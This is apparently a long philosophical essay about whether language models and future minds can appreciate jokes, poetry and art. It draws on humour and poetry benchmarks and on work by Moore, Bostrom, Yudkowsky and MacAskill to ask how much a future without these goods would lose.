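Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, found that understanding the jokes wasn't enough to fix this. An expert judged that one OpenAI model explained more than 85 per cent of the captions well, but giving GPT-4o these explanations raised its accuracy only from 73 to 76 per cent. Telling the models to judge as if they were lawyers, literature students or cartoonists hardly helped. Training GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, labelled with the voters' preferences, raised its accuracy to 82.4 per cent. Five experts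 on the contest averaged 78 per cent on a smaller set of cartoons. The best of them, the magazine's former cartoon editor Bob Mankoff, scored 85.3 per cent.

So GPT-4o could learn the voters' taste from rather few examples, but it hadn't fully learned it from its earlier training on text. Swapping the labels would presumably have produced a model that picked the duller caption. This suggests that what a model calls funny depends heavily on what its makers train it to call funny. It doesn't show that the model's taste was fake, since people's tastes also depend on how they grow up.

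*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested models without any special training on *Cards Against Humanity*, a deliberately offensive party game in which a player fills the gap in a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. Five leading models played 4,947 recorded rounds twice, with the cards in a different order each time. They chose the same card as the human player 13 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. A simple rule that ignored the sentence and picked whichever card won most often in other games did better than any of the models, at 19 per cent.

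This doesn't show that the models' taste is much further from ours than other people's is. Each round had only one human player, so we don't know how often two people would choose the same card, and they might not agree much. For *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7 per cent of them. If that means all three picked the same joke, they would have agreed on about 25 per cent by choosing at random.

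Four of the five models chose cards with jokes about the body in 31 to 40 per cent of their answers, compared with 21 per cent for people. All five chose jokes about politics and identity less often than people did. Fettach and colleagues suspect that this comes from the later stage of training, in which companies discourage offensive answers. If so, a model might pick up a taste in jokes from human writing and then lose part of it when its makers train it to avoid giving offence.

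### Writing jokes

Models can also write jokes, with mixed success. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. People rated answers to 200 prompts on a scale from 0 to 4. The human answers that had won the most votes on oogiri websites averaged 2.56, the middling ones 1.91 and the least popular 1.23. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.80.

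For one prompt, players had to tear up a coupon and say one line. A popular human answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" GPT-4.1's answer was a question about whether the coupon now had zero calories. Raters gave the human answer 2.00 and GPT-4.1's 0.75.

The models then rated the answers, and their funniness scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.17 to 0.27). The researchers had also attached some popular answers to the wrong prompts. People gave these 0.68 on average, but the models gave them between 2.18 and 3.29. Such answers are like the bar joke that ends with "Thursday". People tended to find the answers they could relate to funniest, while the models tended to give the most novel ones the highest scores. If a later model kept this taste and enjoyed what it rated highly, it might delight in what we would call nonsense. But the ratings may reflect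 training more than taste, because companies train models to be positive, and these models rarely gave anything a low mark.

Other results are more favourable to the models. In *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* (2025), the psychologist Malte Elson says that people rate language models' jokes about as highly as those by human authors. His example of a good joke comes from Witscript, a system built by a gag writer, which suggested a sheep as a birthday present for someone who loves knitting. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models by the jokes they write and reports that a model's command of comic techniques, such as conciseness and escalation, matters as well as its size. Its judges were mostly other models, which is a worry given the oogiri results, but on difficult pairs of jokes, models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

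### Poems that pass for human

Poetry tests have mostly measured whether readers can tell who wrote a poem. According to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Porter and Machery found in 2024 that non-experts who compared human poems with poems by GPT-3.5 were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

More recent readers have also struggled to tell AI poems from human ones. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), sixteen people who knew English poetry correctly identified 45 per cent of the AI poems they judged and 42.5 per cent of the human ones. The paper concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets. That goes too far, because the sample was small and it can be hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a poem even if one of them writes much better.

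In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five students of Korean literature ranked poems by how naturally they read as human work. Human poems scored 48.8 out of 80, and poems by GPT-5.2 scored 26.2. When the researchers guided the model with measurable features of poetic form, its score rose to 45.0. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that the poems were equally good.

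Readers may also assume that a machine couldn't have written a poem they admire. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi and Scardapane (2026) asked students at universities in Tokyo to rate Japanese haiku and judge who had written them. The students tended to attribute the haiku they rated highly to people, but their ratings didn't predict whether a person had actually written them.

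None of this shows whether a model can appreciate a poem. Judging poems is a little closer to appreciating them, and models seem worse at it. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared human experts with model judges on 150 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. The experts' and models' scores for theme and for authentic language correlated at only about 0.3, and the models failed to mark poems down for faults in sound and metre that the experts noticed. The paper attributes this to gaps in the training text rather than to the lack of a body that can feel a rhythm.

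People can supply the judgement a model lacks. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a seven-month workshop in which experts repeatedly gave a language model feedback on its poems. A commercial publisher then released a book of the poems, presumably in part because of the experts' taste.

### What the makers want

Engineers might also try to give a model human qualities on purpose. Anthropic's constitution applies words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to Claude, and says that encouraging some human-like qualities "may be actively desirable". Anthropic also hopes that AI's creators can help it "embody the best in humanity".

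These aims are broad, and a wise and virtuous assistant might still be humourless. Aristotle would have disagreed, since he counted ready wit as a virtue, but a model could meet his standard by knowing when to joke, whether or not it enjoyed joking. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. If the first superintelligence were a specialised system for scientific research, its makers might give little thought to its sense of humour.

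Stating an aim is also much easier than achieving it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that developers don't yet know how to give a model the values they choose. The *New Yorker* caption experiment suggests that developers can train a model to make the choices they want, but it is much harder to know whether the model feels the pleasure we feel when we make them.

### Why skill doesn't settle it

The lawyer in the plagiarism case could explain every joke without being amused, and the same might be true of a model that explains, ranks or writes jokes. The model's reports of amusement wouldn't show whether it was amused either. Human writing is full of people saying that something made them laugh, and a model that has learned to continue such writing will produce similar statements where they fit, whether or not it feels anything.

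Poor results don't show that a model feels nothing, though. A four-year-old couldn't explain the weasel cartoon, but she might laugh hard at her father in a silly hat. Someone with terrible taste in jokes may enjoy them more than a critic does.

Elson says that language models don't understand anything they produce. The cartoon scores are evidence against this claim if understanding a joke means being able to explain it, but they are little evidence either way if it means getting the joke as a person who laughs at it does.

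It would help to know whether models prefer playful work when they have a choice. The card game doesn't show this, because the models had to pick a card. Researchers could let a model choose between writing limericks and sorting invoices, and see whether it would give anything up to write the limericks. But most people who write about invoices don't seem to enjoy them, so a model might choose limericks just because a person would say that. A model that had never read about amusement, but still described something like it, would be more convincing. Such a model would be very difficult to train, because so much human writing is at least partly meant to be funny.

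We can't observe other people's amusement directly either. But other people are made much as we are, so when they laugh at a film, the simplest explanation is that they feel roughly what we feel. A language model is made very differently, and its training on human text already explains why it talks as we do. This is a reason to doubt that it feels amused, but it doesn't rule it out. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, Anthropic allows that its own model, Claude, might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

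### Hietalahti's five conditions

The philosopher Jarno Hietalahti, in *Laughing with machines* (2021), argues that a machine doesn't have a sense of humour just because it tells jokes and makes the sound of laughter. To have one like ours, it would also need:

1. a worldview, so that it understands contexts
2. self-consciousness
3. self-reflection, the ability to evaluate itself
4. self-criticism
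5. the ability to lose control, which for a machine means going against its own programming.

Hietalahti considers these conditions necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Researchers can test some of them. To explain the cartoon about Santa, for example, a model must combine knowledge of elves, emails and bad employers. Doing so is part, though not all, of what he means by having a worldview.

Self-reflection and self-criticism can also be partly tested, as in the oogiri study. People rated GPT-4.1's answers 1.62 on average and the best human answers 2.56, while GPT-4.1 rated its own answers 2.90 and the best human answers 2.64. Nobody told it which answers were its own, so it wasn't knowingly favouring them, but it judged its own work poorly. Even a model that judged itself accurately might not be able to laugh at itself, because it would also have to find its failures funny.

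Self-consciousness is harder to test for. A researcher can check whether a model has accurate information about itself, for example by asking it to predict which questions it will get wrong, but having such information doesn't seem to be enough for self-consciousness. A thermostat that reported its own faults would have some, and few people would call it self-conscious.

Hietalahti takes the last condition from the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who described laughter as something that overpowers us. We can easily test whether a model ignores its instructions, but we would normally call that a malfunction. If amusement doesn't require laughter, as most recent philosophers think, a mind could also be amused without losing control.

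Together, the conditions seem too strict for humour in general. A two-month-old baby may enjoy peekaboo, though she has little worldview and no capacity for self-criticism. Hietalahti could reply that he means adult human humour. In that case, a machine might fail all five conditions and still enjoy something simpler.

He also thinks that humans are "optimally flawed for humour", because we know enough to have expectations but not enough to always be right. He asks whether a machine that far surpassed us would still think humour worthwhile, and leaves the question open. Perhaps robots will one day joke among themselves in ways that we don't recognise as joking.

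The card game gives a faint hint of this. Pairs of models picked the same card in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the human players. But much of this agreement may come from the topics of the cards and their position in the list. Fettach and colleagues could predict up to 36 per cent of a model's choices from these, without looking at the sentence the card had to complete. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a marked preference for whichever card came third. Such a preference isn't a sense of humour, but if machines had a sense of humour that we couldn't follow, their choices might look just as arbitrary to us.

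## Does the value of the future depend on such experiences?

Suppose the minds that run the distant future never laugh and have no interest in music or poetry. They might be machines that never had these tastes, or descendants of ours who lost them. Some people would call such a future worthless, however long it lasted. Others would say it was worse than a future with jokes and songs, but still good. A third possibility is that more of some other good, such as friendship or scientific discovery, could fully make up for what was missing.

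Humour and art could matter to the value of the future in roughly the way that different foods matter to a diet. They could be necessary, like vitamin C, without which people eventually die however well they eat otherwise. They could be irreplaceable but not necessary, like chocolate. People who never eat it miss something, since nothing else tastes quite like it, but they can still eat well. Or they could be replaceable, like apples, since people who never eat apples can have pears. It's easy to argue that humour and art are irreplaceable and then wrongly conclude that a future without them couldn't be good.

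### If only pleasure counts

Hedonists think that only pleasure is intrinsically good, so jokes and poems matter only because we enjoy them. Jeremy Bentham concluded that push-pin, a simple children's game, is more valuable than music and poetry if it gives more pleasure. On this view, if every mind in the universe felt the same intense bliss all the time, nothing of value would be missing even if none of them ever heard a joke.

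Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call such minds "happiness machines". They point out that the main theories of wellbeing mostly agree about how to help people today. Money, health and education are useful according to all of them, and people usually feel better when they have friends and beautiful things around them. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind could produce that pleasure without friends or beautiful things.

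Hedonists might then have to regard art as a waste. Suppose a poet experiences 10 units of happiness an hour, and the energy she uses could run fifty machines that each produce 9. Together the machines would produce 450 units an hour, so a strict hedonist would have to prefer them.

David Pearce's view is close to hedonism, but he expects comedy and art to have a place in a much happier world. In a BLTC essay that proposes amplifying the experience of beauty, he accepts that a mathematician wants her proof to be true, not just to feel the thrill of proving something. But he thinks a painting's beauty lies in the viewer's experience, so someone who has that experience isn't missing anything further.

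Even if beauty is subjective, it doesn't seem to follow that only the feeling matters. Someone who loves a painting usually wants to enjoy the painting itself, including its odd perspective and badly drawn dog. If she had the same feeling while looking at a car park, she might reasonably think she had missed something.

John Stuart Mill tried to give poetry a special place within hedonism. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that some pleasures are better in quality than others, because people who know both prefer them. The usual objection is that if these pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, a sufficiently intense bliss could surpass them, and if they are better for some other reason, pleasure isn't the only thing that matters.

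### Whose desires?

Desire theorists think a life goes well if the person living it gets what they want. On this view, a mind that never wanted jokes would lose nothing by not having them.

People alive now might still lose something, since many of us presumably want our descendants to laugh. But it is controversial whether events long after our deaths can be good or bad for us. And if eight trillion humourless minds eventually live, they will outnumber the roughly eight billion people alive now by a thousand to one, so our desires will make little difference if every desire counts equally.

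Desire theories make it rather easy for a future to count as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they were content with "tragically mediocre circumstances". A desire theorist who finds this disturbing could count only the desires people would have if they knew more.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you exactly when you would want to want it if you knew it fully and thought about it as clearly as possible. Bostrom infers that some posthuman pleasures may already be values for us, even though we can't appreciate them yet.

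Lewis's theory could also make humour a value for a mind that has none. If nobody can fully know amusement without having felt it, a mind that has only read about jokes doesn't fully know it, and after a day of feeling amused it might want to continue. But Yudkowsky and Soares's machine that wants only titanium cubes would presumably still choose cubes even after feeling amusement, so humour would not be a value for it. The theory is about what is valuable *for* someone, so losing humour could be a loss for us without being a loss for that machine.

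### Moore's greatest goods

Objective-list theorists can count the appreciation of art as good in itself, whether or not anyone wants it. The best-known defence is in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore tested whether something is intrinsically good by asking whether it would be good if it existed by itself, with no further effects. He concluded that by far the most valuable things we know of are "the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects". He used "human intercourse" to mean mainly personal affection.

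Moore thought that pleasure alone had little value, and that a beautiful object nobody was aware of had almost none. He saw great value in the whole formed when someone perceives what is beautiful about an object and responds with a fitting emotion. On this view, a planet full of galleries with no visitors would be worth very little, and so would a machine that ranked the paintings correctly but felt nothing.

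If Moore was right, a future without art would lose one of the two greatest goods, so it would be much worse, but not worthless, because people could still love each other. Moore thought that loving someone includes appreciating their good qualities, so a mind that couldn't appreciate *anything* would lose much of the value of affection too. But a mind with no interest in art might still appreciate other things, just as plenty of people who never go to concerts appreciate a friend's kindness or the view from a hill.

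Perfectionists, who think that a good life consists of developing important capacities, give a less definite answer. Some, such as Thomas Hurka, start from the capacities central to human nature, and it is unclear what that implies for a machine. Others mainly value difficult achievements. They would admire a great symphony but could also admire a great proof, so a future with enough mathematics might be no worse without music.

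### Does humour belong on the list?

Amusement isn't one of Moore's two great goods, and lists of basic goods often leave it out. The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven, including play and aesthetic experience, and humour could perhaps fit under either. Martha Nussbaum mentions being able to laugh in her list of central human capabilities, but that list is about what a decent society should make possible for its citizens, not what is good in itself.

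The argument for including humour is that enjoying a joke is much like enjoying a poem. Michael Clark holds that an amused person must notice an incongruity and enjoy it at least partly for itself. If enjoying how a sonnet fits together is good in itself, enjoying how a farce fits together seems good in itself too. A drug that made people giggle at nothing would give them the pleasure but not this further good.

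Some jokes are cruel. Moore held that enjoying something evil or ugly is itself a great evil, so if a guard laughs at a prisoner's pain, the laughter makes things worse. But we keep art on the list even though people enjoy well-made propaganda films, and cruel jokes are no more reason to leave humour off it. At most, they show that amusement is good only when its object is fit to laugh at.

A more serious doubt is that humour might be good only because it gives us pleasure and brings us closer to our friends. To apply Moore's test, imagine two pairs of friends who are equally happy and equally fond of each other. One pair spends the evening laughing at the absurdities of their jobs, and the other gets just as much pleasure from lying in a hot spring. Anyone who thinks the first pair has something extra should put humour on the list. Many people probably would, but the example is hard to imagine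 properly, because laughing together is one of the ways friends become fond of each other.

Even if humour belongs on the list, it may not need its own entry. If it is one form of play or aesthetic enjoyment, a future with wonderful music and games but no jokes might lose little.

### Minds that only work

Humour and art could disappear even if nobody wanted to lose them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) criticises the comforting idea that because evolution has so far led to consciousness, reason and culture, it will go on producing things we value. He describes two ways in which it might not, without claiming that either will happen.

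In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", people have learned to copy their minds into computers, and these copies, called uploads, compete for work. An upload can hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing any arithmetic, and then hire other modules to express its thoughts and make its decisions. Uploads that choose to do everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose out to their competitors. Eventually, unconscious modules and huge groups of them may replace all human-like minds. This society would be richer and more advanced than ours, but nobody would be there to benefit.

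In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing but work. He lists things that people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, art, literature and friendship. Our taste for these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that it will always be useful. The most successful minds of the future might do only dull, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

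A small disadvantage would be enough to cause this. Suppose half of all uploads spend some time on music and so leave 5 per cent fewer copies in each generation than the others. After 100 generations, the musicians' share of the population would fall to about 0.6 per cent. If a generation lasted a week, this would take less than two years.

Our population is partly protected from outgrowing the economy at present because we reproduce slowly and most of us don't want as many children as possible. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Bostrom expects that without limits on copying, their numbers would grow faster than the economy until the average upload earned barely enough to keep running. Few uploads could then afford leisure such as concerts.

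Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, worries that as technology removes constraints, people will be tempted to get rid of whatever parts of themselves they no longer need, and that those who refuse will lose out to those who don't. He compares this to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that shed most of its length in the laboratory because it no longer had to infect cells and shorter strands copied themselves faster. But the RNA had everything it needed in the test tube and only had to copy itself. A worker in a complicated economy has to do much more, and we don't know that a mind stripped of its playfulness would do it better. If Minsky was right that our most productive ways of thinking are also the most liable to go wrong, the most inventive firms might be full of minds that enjoy odd ideas.

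Jokes and songs might also survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and a witty speech may show that the speaker has a good brain. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that signalling would preserve them. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates. Second, if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that would take fewer resources than judging it by a comic poem, much as a lender now checks bank statements rather than the borrower's watch. Third, not every display is worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, on the north-west coast of America, competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth.

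Pearce also considers the worry that selection will work against very happy people. He answers in the BLTC essay that parents who can choose their children's genes will prefer cheerful children because they are more rewarding to raise. This may be true of parents, but it is no reason to expect the same preference from a company that makes a million copies of its most productive employee.

Bostrom thinks that people could prevent these outcomes by changing what succeeds, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy themselves. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he argues that it would take a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, or even just a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. He also allows for a possible, more painful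 route. If minds could verifiably commit themselves to an alliance for ever, some that enjoy life might join the winning side in a war over resources and be safe afterwards.

Neither scenario shows that a future without humour and art would be worthless. The outsourcers' world is worthless because nobody in it is conscious, and a module that wrote excellent jokes wouldn't improve it. The workers' world contains conscious minds, and Bostrom calls it "radically impoverished" rather than worthless. It has also lost all fourteen things on his list. If the workers had lost only humour and kept love, literature, friendship and the rest, it would be much less obvious that anything terrible had happened.

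### One good moment for ever

Yudkowsky goes further in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless human morals, or the standards by which we revise them, shape it reliably and in detail. He would welcome a civilisation of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks that values like ours won't appear in a mind unless something puts them there, and that leaving out even one of them could ruin the future.

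He imagines three minds that each have nearly all human values:

- One doesn't get bored. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
- Another doesn't care whether its feelings correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, but it hasn't.
- The third doesn't value experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure this is possible.

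One omission can do so much damage because these minds are very good at getting what they value. Suppose the mind without boredom gives the best joke in the universe a score of 10 and the second best 9.99. We would soon want to hear the second joke, but this mind never has a reason to tell it, because the first joke always scores higher.

The moment it repeats could therefore be a joke, or the last movement of a symphony. Its future would then contain far more amusement or musical enjoyment than all of human history, and would still seem dreadfully dull. That suggests that humour and art aren't enough to make a future good, but it doesn't show that a good future needs them. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky says he would put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

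Hedonists would reject the example, because they think that if a moment is the best possible, a future that repeats it is the best possible future. Other people may also doubt that such a future would be worthless. Every day somebody hears Mozart's clarinet quintet for the first time, and we don't think today's listener gets less out of it because thousands of others have had much the same experience. If the mind forgot each performance before the next began, its future would be a little like that. Most of us would also probably prefer such a future to an empty universe. So it seems more plausible that losing boredom would remove much of the future's value than that it would remove all of it.

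The example also assumes that one set of values controls the whole future. If a million minds shared the universe and none objected to repetition, one might replay a joke while another replayed a symphony. The universe would then contain considerable variety, though no mind wanted it or experienced much of it. But if those minds competed, they would face Bostrom's problem instead.

### How much can one flaw cost?

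MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes two ways to improve the future. We can reduce the chance that the future has almost no value, for instance because we go extinct, or we can improve the futures in which we survive. His essay opens a series by the research organisation Forethought, whose contributors argue that the second could matter at least as much as the first.

In the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. If a fifty-fifty gamble between extinction and the best future we could feasibly reach is better than getting some other future for certain, that other future is worth less than half as much as the best one.

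We can use the same test on humour and art. Suppose we must choose between a guaranteed future without them and a gamble that would either restore them or end in extinction. Someone who thinks the future would be worthless without them should accept a 99 per cent risk of extinction. Someone who thinks it would be 95 per cent as good should accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. Someone who thinks other goods could fully make up for them should accept no risk. Few people would take the 99 per cent risk, so few can really believe that a future without humour and art would be worthless.

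Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and able to choose among many different cultures. They explain how such a world could still have lost most of its possible value. It might treat digital minds badly, or ban the most valuable goods, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. In other futures, nearly everyone might live the same life, optimised in every detail. People might not notice that anything was wrong, just as a society that had lost its sense of humour might not notice the loss.

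To show how one flaw could do this, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others scores just 0.034, while one in the top thousandth scores about 0.48.

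A forum post, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that a future can be worse than nothing, for example if people spread suffering wild animals across the universe. Multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give such a future a negative value. Allowing negative factors wouldn't solve the problem, because two of them would give a positive product, and a world that was both miserable and unjust might be rated as rather good.

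The result also depends on how we list the factors. If art as a whole counts as one factor and scores 0.8, it reduces the value of the future by a fifth. If we count music, poetry, painting, dance and comedy separately, and each scores 0.8, together they reduce it by about two-thirds. The world would be the same in both cases, so we need a reason to choose one way of counting over the other. The factors may also not be independent, since a society that values friendship and freedom is probably more likely to keep its humour.

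Even if most possible futures would miss most of the value, the actual future might not. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose we give a future separate scores from 0 to 10 for pleasure, variety and appreciation. Appreciation here means how much its inhabitants understand things and value them for their own sake. We could then add the three scores or multiply them.

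| Future | Pleasure | Variety | Appreciation | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of everything | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |
| Happy and varied, with no appreciation | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| The same, with a little appreciation | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 |
| One perfect concert, repeated for ever | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

If we add the scores, the future with no appreciation is exactly as good as the balanced future, which has some of everything, because extra pleasure and variety make up for the missing appreciation. If we multiply them, that future and the endless concert are both worthless. A hedonist would look only at the first column and rank the balanced future last.

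A formula in between could multiply pleasure by variety, then let appreciation increase the result by up to 100 per cent. If pleasure and variety were both 9, a future would be worth 81 with no appreciation and 162 with the maximum. Losing all appreciation would then halve the value, a very serious loss, but the future would still be well worth having.

Moore would have rejected simple addition, because he thought that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that enjoying a beautiful thing, for example, is worth far more than the pleasure and the thing would be separately. But this doesn't commit him to multiplying the values of the parts, since on his view affection can still be very valuable in a world without art.

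For appreciation to score zero, minds would have to stop valuing proofs, landscapes and their friends' characters for their own sake, as well as jokes and poems. If they stopped caring only about jokes and poems, the first future's score for appreciation might fall from 6 to 4. Its product would then fall from 216 to 144, so it would keep two-thirds of its value even if we multiply the scores.

Whether we add or multiply value *across* a civilisation also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views on which each region of space contributes to the total independently of the others. On these views, one arrangement of matter is the most valuable for the resources it uses, and the best future copies it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a whole planet that flourishes for an age, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Someone with such a view could think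 that each planet needs pleasure, variety and appreciation, and still see nothing wrong with a billion identical planets.

Ordinary lives give us some evidence about which formula is right. A small proportion of people get no pleasure from music, although they hear it normally and enjoy other things. Their lives clearly have value, but they would have none if music were a factor that multiplied everything else in a life. Darwin called the loss of his taste for poetry and music "a loss of happiness", but he still had his family, novels to read and his research on earthworms. His later life seems to have been somewhat worse for the loss but still well worth living.

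It is much harder to find a person who appreciates nothing at all and has a good life. Some severely depressed people come close to appreciating nothing, but they have usually lost pleasure as well, so we can't tell which loss makes their lives worse.

Lacking these experiences might also matter differently for a whole future than for a single life. If one person can't enjoy music, plenty of others still can. A future in which *nobody* enjoyed music or jokes might involve a further loss, just as the death of a language's last speaker seems to take away more than one person's ability to talk. We can't judge how large that loss would be from the life of one tone-deaf person.

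## Would it be a loss if later minds enjoyed other things instead?

Later minds might have no interest in our jokes and songs because they have pleasures of their own. Imagine people a thousand years from now who spend their evenings on an art called skelling, which no unenhanced person can follow. They laugh at it until they cry and talk about it for weeks. When one of them finds *Twelfth Night* in an archive and stages it, the audience enjoys it about as much as we enjoy peekaboo.

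These people no longer care for what we consider one of the best comedies ever written, and to them it is like a baby's game. To judge whether the exchange was a good one, we need a way to compare the two views without assuming that one of them is right.

### Asking people who know both

Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge which is better. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. If they would accept more discontent to keep it, and wouldn't exchange it for any amount of the other, it is also higher in quality.

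This seems to favour skelling, because the later minds prefer it and have also seen *Twelfth Night*, while we know only the play. But Mill also wanted his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. The later minds have watched the play without enjoying it, so they are like a man with no sense of smell who says music is better than roses. Mill thought people often lose their capacity for the higher pleasures through lack of time or opportunity, and then settle for lower ones because they can't enjoy anything else.

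On this strict version of the test, adults aren't competent to judge peekaboo either, since none of us can now enjoy it as a baby does. Yet most of us are confident we gained by growing up. We might say adult comedy draws on a much greater understanding of other people and the world, but the later minds could say the same about skelling.

An enhanced person might remember loving *Twelfth Night*, but the enhancement could have changed her standards along with her abilities. Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Aliens take over people in their sleep. The victims can no longer feel love, ambition or faith, but they keep all their memories, so they can compare both kinds of life. They all think the new one is enormously better and try to convert everyone else, yet few viewers want to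 join them.

The reviewer points out that anti-Communists in the 1950s and segregationists in the American South also thought that people with new values had been brainwashed. The change in the judges' values doesn't show that they changed for the worse. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021) quotes the philosopher L. A. Paul, who asks whether someone facing such a choice should go by her present preferences or the ones she will have afterwards. Neither answer seems right in every case. If she goes only by her present preferences, she may never learn to like anything new, but going only by her later ones would mean that she should take any drug that would make her glad she had taken it.

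### Values we haven't discovered yet

On Lewis's theory, which Bostrom uses, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully, so skelling could already be one of your values. Bostrom infers that we can explore posthuman ways of living without giving up our present values, since exploring may show us what those values include.

According to Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Agar has an example that makes this more plausible. A music lover who doesn't yet understand Bach's Mass in B minor may already have it among her musical values, if she would enjoy it once she knew it well. But Agar objects that this view can take values away as well as add them. Posthumans with a very keen sense of smell might take a refined pleasure in dog excrement, but that doesn't give us a reason to want our children to enjoy it. He compares Bostrom to someone prepared to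 buy a house "sight unseen".

Vaccari agrees, and adds that something unknown can't be a reason for anything. You can sensibly agree to go kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because you know that it is safe and that you enjoy flying. We know much less about skelling, but it would count somewhat in its favour if the people who enjoyed it were otherwise curious, affectionate and sane. Bostrom also needs to claim only that there *may* be great undiscovered values, which is a reason to look for them rather than to commit to them.

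The theory has more trouble when the gap between minds is very wide. In Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, humans devoted to serving ants set up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want has an answer, because ants would have to be different from what they are to understand what humans do. So Lewis's theory works well for the music lover and the Mass, but it may be no help with pleasures as far beyond us as physics is beyond an ant.

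### Is it parochial to prefer our own tastes?

Some people think it would be fine for greater minds to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium, organised by the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place. In a book that Blackford discusses, Ted Chu calls the goal of maximising human happiness "egocentric complacency" at best. He wants us to create non-biological "cosmic beings" that would carry evolution further. On such a view, it would be parochial to regret that these beings won't laugh at *Twelfth Night*, since they would have evolved beyond us.

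It would certainly be parochial to call skelling worthless because we can't follow it. An Englishman who can't follow Japanese comedy because he doesn't speak Japanese has no grounds for calling it worthless. But we can prefer our own comedy without making that mistake. A father may treasure his daughter's drawing of a horse while knowing that other children draw better ones.

Blackford asks why anybody should serve a cosmic purpose that has nothing to do with what they already value. He doubts that a goal could have authority over us regardless of our desires. People who disagree would still need to show that a more intelligent successor's life would be better than ours, and its greater intelligence doesn't establish this. If the successor felt nothing, for example, it would have no pleasures to compare with ours.

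Wanting posthumans to exist also doesn't commit anyone to wanting them to replace us. Bostrom says we should strongly oppose painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with the same number of very similar people, because "Human beings are not disposable." He hopes that as many existing people as possible will get the chance to become posthuman. Someone could therefore look forward to skelling and still reject the idea of a worthy successor.

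### Agar on Jane Austen

Agar opposes only radical enhancement. According to the philosopher John Danaher's *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Agar thinks modest enhancement is good for the person who has it, but radical enhancement may not be.

Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) defends what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) adds that we should judge an enhancement by human standards, not by how much it increases some capacity. Agar thinks we value achievements more when we can accurately imagine ourselves achieving them. Someone who has run for a bus has some idea what it is like to win an Olympic sprint, but little idea what it would be like to run as fast as a cheetah.

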